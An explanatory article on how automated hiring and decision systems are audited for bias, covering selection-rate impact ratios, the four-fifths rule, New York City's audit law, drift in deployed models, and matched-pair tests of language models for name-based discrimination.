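# Bias audits, stress tests and production monitoring of automated decision systems

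## What is tested, and four views of how to test it

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation determines or influences a decision about a person. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, lenders to score borrowers, welfare agencies to pick out claims for investigation, and hospitals to rank patients by risk. Usually one company, the vendor, builds the software, and another organisation, the deployer, uses it to make decisions. People test the software because it may treat some groups worse than others and may fail in conditions its builders did not expect. The testing methods come from several professions, which do not always agree on what counts as a good result.

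### One application, from résumé to outcome

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. Her résumé and her answers on the form are the data. The software turns them into features, such as years of experience, certificates, and words that match the job description. A model combines the features into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or above a threshold, say 0.60, the system recommends her for an interview. A recruiter sees the recommendation and makes the decision. If the firm hires her, her later performance is the outcome label, which shows whether the decision was right. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes much the same chain, but with a first step that sorts applicants into job categories.

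A tester can examine a system at any of these points, and the choice affects what the test finds. The data may leave out whole groups. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff use a search platform called TalentClue to draw up shortlists for employers. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were completely absent from five years of records. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have trimmed the dataset. Testing a scoring model would not have revealed this gap. At the level of features, the same platform let staff filter candidates directly by sex and age. Other systems often use such characteristics indirectly, as when a postcode serves as a proxy for ethnicity.

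For the score and the threshold, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets out a simple procedure. The tester takes an application x, makes a copy x′ in which the protected characteristics take the values of the privileged group, and computes the shift in score:

Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

The tester also records whether the two versions fall on different sides of the threshold. If the warehouse applicant scores 0.57 and her copy under a man's name scores 0.61, then Δ = −0.04 and she loses the interview because of her name. If the scores were 0.72 and 0.76, Δ would be the same, but she would be recommended under either name. A tester who counts only flipped decisions misses the second case, which matters if the recruiter reads down a ranked list and stops before the end.

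Recommendations are easier to test than the human decision, since a tester with the logs can count the share of each group that received one. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), drawing on earlier research into AI-assisted decisions, warns that the real choice often happens before the recruiter looks, when software filters and orders the candidates. A recruiter who reads 20 profiles out of 400 can choose only among those 20. In Barcelona, the agency kept no record of the keywords its analysts searched for or the candidates a search left out, and it did not systematically collect data on what happened after a shortlist went to the employer. It therefore matters whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole process. Cen and Alur observe that New York City's law on hiring audits leaves this open.

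### Before release, at intervals, or all the time

A test before release uses old records or invented cases. The tester can try any input, including situations that have not yet arisen, without harming any applicant. This requires only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and read outputs without seeing the code.

A periodic audit examines logged decisions, typically once a year. It covers real applicants and, if the auditor has the data, real recruiters, but only their past decisions and outcomes. Continuous monitoring recomputes the same measures as decisions come in. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the commercial tool Amazon SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when a window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The free toolkits AIF360 and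 Fairlearn, according to the same paper, assess a model only when someone runs them.

The Barcelona records show how much an audit's result can depend on its date. The agency shortlisted men more often than women by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and by under 1.3 points in 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no documented retraining or deliberate fix in between. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, which by itself would have halved the gap to a little over 3 points. It is unknown why the gap narrowed further, though fiercer competition for vacancies may have changed who applied.

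### Counting right and wrong decisions

When outcome labels exist, a tester can get most of what they need from a table of four counts. The table below is an invented example for 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom would do the job well.

| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 160 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 240 |
| Not recommended | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
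| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all applicants who would do well, 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of good applicants whom the system turns away, 40 out of 200, also 20%. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it recommends, 80 out of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of recommendations that are right, 160 out of 240, or 67%. In hiring, a false negative hurts the applicant, but in fraud detection "positive" means "suspected", so a false positive hurts the person flagged.

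Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the system. Write b for the base rate, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

precision = (1 − FNR) × b / [(1 − FNR) × b + FPR × (1 − b)]

If both error rates stay the same but the base rate falls to 5%, the system recommends 40 good applicants and 95 unsuitable ones. Precision drops from 67% to 30%, although the software is no worse at telling applicants apart. Hospitals face the same problem. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied a widely known sepsis warning system across 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 3.3% of them. Precision was 14.5% when the researchers counted each patient once, so about six in seven warnings were false. Counting every prediction separately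 lowered it to 4%.

Errors in hiring are also hard to measure because a firm usually doesn't learn how well the people it rejected would have done, so it cannot count its false negatives. Lenders have the same problem with the loans they refused. Researchers have tried to estimate performance and fairness without labels, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points to impossibility theorems that limit what such estimates can achieve. Many audits therefore compare only decisions and do not measure errors.

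### Why behaviour changes when the code does not

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, in its decisions, or in how the two relate to real outcomes. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, makes the usual distinction between data drift, in which the inputs change, and concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes.

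The arrival of COVID-19 produced data drift on a large scale. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from an earlier version of the same sepsis system at a fixed threshold. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the third week before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

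Inputs can also change because staff fill in forms differently. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that anaesthetists at one institution began to record the ASA score, a standard grade of a patient's fitness for surgery, more often once the pandemic began, and continued to do so after the first wave. A model that uses this field then receives different inputs even for identical patients. Slower changes can also make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

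The relation between a system's outputs and reality can change while the outputs stay the same. Cook County, Illinois, assigns each home a taxable value and leaves it in force for up to three years. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) measured how far the county over-assessed cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The measure was the slope of the assessment-to-price ratio against price, both in logarithms, where zero means that neither group is favoured. In the southern suburbs, the slope went from −0.46 to −0.38 while the 2017 values were still in force. Prices had risen faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones, which brought them closer to the inflated assessments. The system became fairer without any change to the assessments, and a different market could equally have made it less fair.

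Many newer systems use a language model that the deployer rents from a provider, so the provider can change what the deployer is using. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for instance by adding safety filters, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1, under the same dated name and with identical prompts, how much to invest in a startup whose founder's name and university varied. Taken together, the nine measured effects had changed (p = 0.005). The premium for an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. No single effect passed the stricter statistical test, so the study provides evidence that the overall pattern changed, but not that any particular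 bias rose or fell. An auditor who sees only the outputs also cannot tell whether the provider changed the delivery or replaced the model.

Finally, a system's own decisions can feed back into its inputs. If a screening tool sends few women to interview, few women enter the records of successful hires, and the next model learns from those records.

### Four views

Regulators and employment statisticians compare the share of each group that receives the favourable decision, often using an impact ratio (one group's share divided by that of the most-selected group). They hold that the employer must explain a large gap, whether or not anyone intended it.

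Economists and many auditors of language models compare matched cases. They submit two applications that differ in only one detail, such as the name, and count any difference in treatment as bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to labour-market experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications under distinctively White or Black names and compared the callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) follows a later experiment of this kind as closely as is possible with language models.

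Safety engineers use simulation to search for failures. Dangerous conditions are rare, so past records contain few of them. Engineers therefore generate edge cases (rare or extreme inputs the builders may not have planned for) and run stress tests before anyone depends on the system.

Operators of live systems and some auditors want continuous measurement because some failures appear only in real use. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) ranks monitoring after release as the strongest evidence of how a system performs in its actual setting.

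The US federal government no longer supports the group-outcome view. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the provisions of federal employment law on unintended group disparities are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reads and applies them. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out to its clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face liability. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

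An organisation can use all of these methods at once. The per-decision procedure has a batch version that reports selection rates by group alongside the matched comparisons. Galdón-Clavell proposes continuous measurement as an addition to pre-release tests and independent audits. Disagreements arise when the methods produce different results or when there is money for only one.

One disagreement is about what counts as bias. Suppose the warehouse system rewards a forklift certificate that fewer women hold. Swapping the name on an application changes nothing, so the matched test finds no bias, but the group comparison shows a gap. People have to decide on legal and moral grounds whether that gap is discrimination or a fair reflection of the job, because neither test measures this. Another disagreement is about averages, which can hide a gap in part of the data. In Barcelona, women made up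 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance, but they fared clearly worse than men in shortlists for full-time jobs.

Engineers and operators also disagree about how well a test predicts performance in use. A simulated rush of applications depends on assumptions that may be wrong, but live data reveals a failure only after it has affected people. It is also unclear whom to trust with the testing. The vendor knows how the scoring works but wants to sell it, the deployer holds the decision records but may be liable for what they show, and an outsider has fewer such interests but often little access. For example, neither the agency that relied on the TalentClue platform nor the auditors could see its matching logic or any internal fairness results.

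## Comparing selection rates between groups

An outcome audit largely avoids the problem of access because the auditor only needs to know how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. The audit can therefore be done even if the vendor keeps its scoring secret. The same method works for a language model, a simple points formula or a human recruiter, so an employer can compare its software with the people who did the job before.

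The auditor doesn't need outcome labels either. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls this an understandable reason for regulators to choose the impact ratio, since auditors can compute it on live data. Comparing selection rates can also take less data. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that, for an income-prediction model, comparing true positive rates between groups took about 1.6 times as many records.

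The main argument for the method, though, is that it measures what happened to people. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on invented profiles, describes itself as a screen to run before release, and contrasts this with an audit of a deployer's actual applicants or borrowers. The US Supreme Court took up the idea in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants, an effect that anyone with the applicant records could have measured. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the consequences of a practice could make it unlawful.

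Finally, the results are easy to publish. A reader who has the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group can recompute every ratio and compare employers or years.

### The audit that New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains how the law works.

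The employer must first establish whether the law covers its tool. The law covers only tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or something similar to produce a simplified output, such as a score, a tag or a ranking. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of overruling, in which staff pick ten applicants to interview and software then removes those it rates a poor fit. If the warehouse recruiter gave the software's score exactly the same weight as her own reading of the résumé, the law would not apply.

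The audit covers only employees being considered for promotion and people who have applied for a specific position. The answers to common questions in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) exclude software that scans a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. A search through registered jobseekers, like the one in Barcelona, could therefore go unaudited if the jobseekers had not applied for the vacancy.

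The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and may combine records from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a combined audit only if it contributed its own records. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the department has never defined, the auditor may use test data obtained in some other way, and the published summary must explain where that data came from. The auditor may not guess anyone's race or sex from a name or photograph, so an employer that never asked applicants for this information may have to use test data.

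The auditor then sorts applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combined groups. The categories come from the EEO-1, the form on which larger US employers report their workforce demographics each year. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end that reporting, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), so the city's definition may soon refer to a form that employers no longer file.

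If the tool sorts people into those who move forward and those who do not, the auditor computes two figures for each group:

selection rate = number selected / number who applied

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

In the city's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) move forward, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. Among the combined groups, Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.789, but there are only 17 of them, of whom 7 move forward. One more success would raise their ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here, but must still publish the group's numbers and justify the exclusion.

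Many tools score applicants, and the employer sets the cut-off. The auditor then finds the median score of the whole sample and computes each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's. The auditor doesn't need to know the cut-off to use this method, but it can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the interview rates are 5% for women and 15% for men, a ratio of 0.33.

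The city's example of a scored tool, in which software rated 168 applicants for "culture fit", also shows how unstable the ratios are in a small sample. Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, but there are only 12 of them, 3 of whom scored above the median. The top rate, 75%, is shared by 16 Hispanic men and 4 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Those four are 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor cannot leave them out. If all four had scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and everyone else's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter.

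The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the vendor. That rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for either company during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer is still responsible for making sure an audit took place.

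Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), which proposes nine items for every audit report, credits the New York rules with requiring this count and the source of the data. Readers can use the count to test how much the missing people could change the ratios. In the city's first example, the auditor left out 250 people. Even if all 250 had been women whom the tool rejected, the women's ratio would have fallen only to 0.81.

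Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaching that law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. How many employers publish anything depends on enforcement. Without a legal minimum, most readers compare the published ratios with 0.8.

### Where 0.8 comes from, and what it misses

In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, as it appears in EEOC regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above 80%. Adverse impact here means a difference in selection rates large enough to call for a justification. An employer can justify the difference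 with a validity study, for example by showing that its test scores predict job performance.

The same paragraph contains exceptions, which people quoting the rule tend to omit. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive made the applicant pool unusual. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

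Statistical significance is a matter of how easily chance could have produced the gap. The usual calculation is the pooled two-proportion z-test. Let p₁ and p₂ be the selection rates of two groups with n₁ and n₂ applicants, and let p be the selection rate of everyone together:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, because a gap at least that large would occur only one time in twenty if the underlying rates were equal.

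If an employer selects 300 of 600 men and 76 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 38%, and the impact ratio is 0.76. The pooled rate is 376 out of 800, or 47%, which gives a standard error of about 0.041. Dividing the 0.12 difference in rates by 0.041 gives a z of about 2.9. If the two groups had the same underlying selection rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a thousand.

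An employer a quarter of the size selects 75 of 150 men and 19 of 50 women. The rates and the ratio are the same, but the denominator doubles to 0.082, so z falls to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. The table adds an invented third case, a large job platform.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule alone | Significance test alone |
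|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger employer | 300 of 600 | 76 of 200 | 0.76 | 2.9 | flags | flags |
| Smaller employer | 75 of 150 | 19 of 50 | 0.76 | 1.5 | flags | does not flag |
| Job platform | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,250 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 10.6 | does not flag | flags |

The platform passes the four-fifths rule even though chance is very unlikely to explain its gap in selection rates, which meant about 750 women missed out on an interview. The significance test has the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants it will flag a gap too small to matter.

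Used alone, the rule gives many false alarms for small employers. If the smaller employer picked 47% of its applicants by lottery, the ratio between men's and women's selection rates would still fall below 0.8 about one time in five, with either sex at a disadvantage. For the larger employer, this would happen about 1% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculated false alarms and missed cases for a range of true passing rates, and concluded that the rule would miss many real cases of discrimination and also flag fair procedures a substantial fraction of the time.

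However, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a disparity at a small employer. With 200 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the employer's impact ratio runs from about 0.52 to 1.12, so the women's underlying chance of selection could be anywhere from about half the men's to slightly higher.

The larger employer's interval runs from 0.63 to 0.92. It excludes 1, so there is good evidence of a gap, but it includes 0.8, so the data do not establish that the underlying ratio is below four-fifths. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) marks audit verdicts of this kind as unsettled, and found that they were also more likely to change when the same models were run under different numerical settings. The different settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43. These figures are only a rough guide, because the verdicts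 share records and the contrast comes mainly from one type of model. Still, an auditor who reports 0.76 without an interval leaves out information that readers need to judge whether the verdict is settled.

Even when an audit covers everybody who applied, sampling error matters if the audit is meant to show whether the tool tends to favour men and will do so again next year. Last year's applicants are then a sample of those the tool might have received, and the difference in selection rates could be partly due to chance. There is no sampling error if the audit is only meant to describe what happened last year.

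### How many applicants an audit needs

An auditor can work out in advance whether there will be enough data. Singh and colleagues give a formula that, for selection rates, becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/w + p₂(1 − p₂)/(1 − w)] / (d − t)²

Here n is the total number of applicants, w is the share who belong to the first group, d is the true gap the auditor wants to detect, and t is the largest gap the auditor is prepared to tolerate, often zero. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning that if the gap is d, the audit will detect it four times in five. The auditor has to get the rates from an earlier audit, old data or a small pilot.

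Reliably detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 38%, with three-quarters of applicants in the first group, takes about 700 applicants. The larger employer has enough, with 800. The smaller one has 200 a year, so a single year of records gives it roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting the gap. It would need three and a half years of records to reach 700, and by then the vendor may have changed the model or the applicant pool may have changed.

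The number of applicants needed rises steeply for selective employers. If the selection rates were 5% and 3.8%, the impact ratio would still be 0.76, but the audit would need about 11,400 applicants. The number rises even more steeply when the auditor wants to show that a gap exceeds some tolerance. With a top rate of 50%, the four-fifths line corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points. To show that a true gap of 12 points is larger than 10, the auditor would need about 25,000 applicants, because d − t has shrunk from 0.12 to 0.02 and the formula squares it. Very few employers could prove that their tool falls below four-fifths, rather than just that it has some gap.

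Comparing more groups makes a low ratio more likely to arise by chance. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 47% chance of selection, and each of New York's 14 combined groups has 100 applicants. Some groups will do better than others by luck, and each ratio uses the highest group's selection rate as its denominator. The lowest ratio would typically be about 0.7. Each group would need about 265 applicants, or 3,700 in all, before the typical lowest ratio rose to 0.8. Small audits will therefore often show at least one ratio below 0.8 even when the tool treats all groups identically.

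A small employer has a few ways round this, each with a drawback. It can combine several years of records, though the early ones may describe a different tool. It can join other employers in a combined audit, which New York permits even when they hire for different kinds of job, but the combined figure may not show what happens at any one of them. It can also use test data where the law allows, which lets the auditor choose the size of each group. For the 50% and 38% example, a roughly even split reduces the required sample from 700 to about 530. However, the test data would not come from the employer's own applicants, so the audit would no longer measure what happened to them, which was its main advantage.

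### The four-fifths rule in court

Many technical papers treat the four-fifths rule as if it were the law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States, and *AgentFairBench* presents the 80% comparison as the legal doctrine's test. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that this confuses one regulator's rule of thumb with a whole body of law. They argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others.

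These cases are brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion attacking the EEOC's reading of that law, sets out the three steps of a case. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

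An impact ratio bears only on the first step and doesn't settle it. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim based on the contrast between the mostly white and mostly non-white workforces at an Alaskan salmon cannery, because the workers had not identified the practice that produced it. The parties may also dispute which groups to compare. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whose numbers look different when compared with the borough's population than with the whole city's. They also report that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and that respectable tests occasionally disagree, leaving the judge to choose between them.

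They also show that the rule changed when it was adopted in fairness software. The Guidelines compare each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, while a common version in the technical literature compares a disadvantaged group with the majority or privileged one. Suppose a tool selects 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which raises no concern, but the ratio to the Asian rate, which both the Guidelines and New York require, is 0.75.

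The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool selects 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.97, but the second group's rejection rate is two and a half times the first's. For hiring, the Guidelines specify the selection rate. A programmer who applies the same formula to fraud flags or loan defaults has to choose which outcome to count, and that choice can change whether the tool passes the audit.

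The rule, however, was meant as a screening device. The Guidelines state what enforcement agencies will generally regard as evidence of adverse impact, and Watkins and colleagues describe the rule as a tool that regulators with limited resources use out of court. An agency that cannot investigate every employer needs a quick way to choose among them, and a ratio takes a minute to compute. Agencies are already expected to look further under the exceptions for small samples and for significant smaller gaps. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" provision, they also usually start with the whole selection process for a job and examine its individual parts only if the whole has an adverse impact.

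This is a good defence of the rule as the agencies wrote it, but their support for it is weakening. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the Guidelines effective January 2027. The rescission would not change Title VII, and New York's impact ratio has its own basis in city law.

The defence is weaker for software that uses 0.8 as a target. Suppose the larger employer's vendor adjusts the model until it selects 81 of the 200 women, while still selecting 300 of the 600 men. The impact ratio is now 0.81, which a fairness toolkit would report as a pass. But the z-score of 2.3 is still statistically significant, and a woman the tool rejected could cite it in court.

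## Comparing matched cases that differ in one detail

A matched-pair test shows whether the software would treat a woman and an equally qualified man alike. Adjusting a model until enough women pass changes the impact ratio but doesn't show this. In a matched pair, the two applications are identical except for a detail such as the name, so the employer can't attribute a difference in the results to qualifications, as it often can with a gap in selection rates.

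The test also needs no real applicants. A vendor can run it before its first sale, and an employer with 200 applicants a year can submit thousands of pairs without asking anybody's race or sex. If the tester changes one detail at a time, the results show which detail affects the software's output. The employer can then take a specific step, such as hiding names, whereas a low impact ratio doesn't indicate what to fix.

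### Correspondence studies

Economists call this kind of experiment a correspondence study. In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports a gap of 1.6 points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

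Software allows a stricter comparison than field experiments do. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field experimenters have to vary the résumés and rely on large samples. With a program that keeps no memory between requests, the tester can submit both versions and compare the answers pair by pair. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did this with 14 language models and 6,006 real job postings. For each posting, the researchers built four pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked each model whether to call the candidate, yes or no. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies the same design to medicine.

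### How to run the test

The tester starts with a set of base cases, such as résumés with no name. Some should fit the job and some should not, because a biased system can promote a weak candidate as well as demote a strong one. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use a language model to write the base résumés and add the detail that signals the candidate's group in a separate step. A model that wrote a "woman's résumé" from scratch might change the qualifications too. They also recommend scoring the résumés with a model from a different family, since a model may favour text in its own style.

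Next, the tester chooses the signal. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) chose Japanese given names whose final sound and final written character are strongly associated with one sex. They dropped any name whose pronunciation both sexes use, and gave every candidate Japan's most common surname, Sato. They used 12 names for each sex because, with only one pair, a reaction to a particular name would look like a reaction to women.

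The tester should also check that the software can detect the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models which ethnic group each version of a résumé suggested. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If a model can't recognise a signal, its failure to react shows little about how it treats the group.

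The tester then submits every version. If the system compares several candidates at once, each version should appear equally often in each position. The tester should also submit some versions more than once, because language models can give different answers to the same request. Hoffstedde and colleagues found this by accident when they removed the names in one part of their study, which made the male and female requests identical. The two scores still differed in 17% of pairs, even though they had set the models' temperature (the amount of deliberate randomness) to zero.

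### Average shifts and flipped decisions

The analysis compares the two versions within each pair. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of applications for the warehouse job to each of three systems and, for each pair, subtracts the score under the man's name from the score under the woman's.

| System | Average shift in score | Only the man's version passes | Only the woman's version passes | Decisions that flip | Gap in pass rates |
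|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 12 | 2 | 1.4% | 1 point |
| B | −0.02 | 70 | 30 | 10% | 4 points |
| C | 0.00 | 100 | 100 | 20% | none |

Systems A and B lower women's scores by the same average amount, but B flips seven times as many decisions because more of its scores lie close to the threshold, where a small change can reverse the result. In System C, the name decides the result for one pair in five, so some women lose an interview because of their name. These flips are equally common in each direction, leaving no average shift in scores and no gap in pass rates, so System C would look fair on either measure.

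The usual significance test for flips is McNemar's. Write b for the number of pairs in which only the first version passes, and c for the number in which only the second does:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. System A gives 5.8, system B 15.2 and system C almost zero. The test is sensitive because the formula ignores pairs in which both versions get the same decision. If 1,000 unmatched men and 1,000 unmatched women had applied to system B, and 50% of the men and 46% of the women had passed, the z-test for selection rates would give 1.8, which is not significant. Most of the variation in that comparison comes from differences between applicants, and pairing removes it.

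Real models' decisions also flip in both directions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) called only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap was 2.1 points, but the decision flipped in 5.8% of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names, but its decisions flipped in 15% of pairs, with roughly 2,180 flips favouring the Black name and 1,460 the White one.

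In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for decisions that flip in opposite directions when the name changes, and so cancel out in the average. They had four models write nearly a million short summaries of invented résumés, with each résumé appearing under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and sex. Three sentences of each summary gave facts and the fourth assessed the candidate's fit for the job. Two of the four models then rated the fit from 1 to 10. If k of a résumé's eight versions reached the pass mark, the share of pairs in which one version passed and the other failed was k(8 − k)/28. With two passes out of eight, that is 43%.

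When the judges read the original résumés, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the assessing sentence, these differences disappeared or became negligible. An audit of selection rates would have shown an improvement, but with a pass mark of 6, the average share of matched pairs with different outcomes rose from 5.6% to 8.8% for one judge and from 2.9% to 10.2% for the other.

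Some of this instability has little to do with names. Nghiem and colleagues also reran each summary under the same name. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name altered the assessing sentence unusually strongly, rerunning with the same name did too. A tester who counts flips without this comparison will attribute ordinary randomness to the name. The overlap also suggests a simple safeguard, in which a deployer runs each application twice and sends the unstable ones to a person.

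### Simple prompts and realistic ones

Many early tests gave the model a résumé and a short instruction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with the same setup, told each model not to discriminate, and found a difference close to zero in interview rates between Black and White candidates. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three leading commercial models began to favour Black candidates by 6–9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 2 points to 11.

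Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but instructing them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. In every setting, the gaps favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted it.

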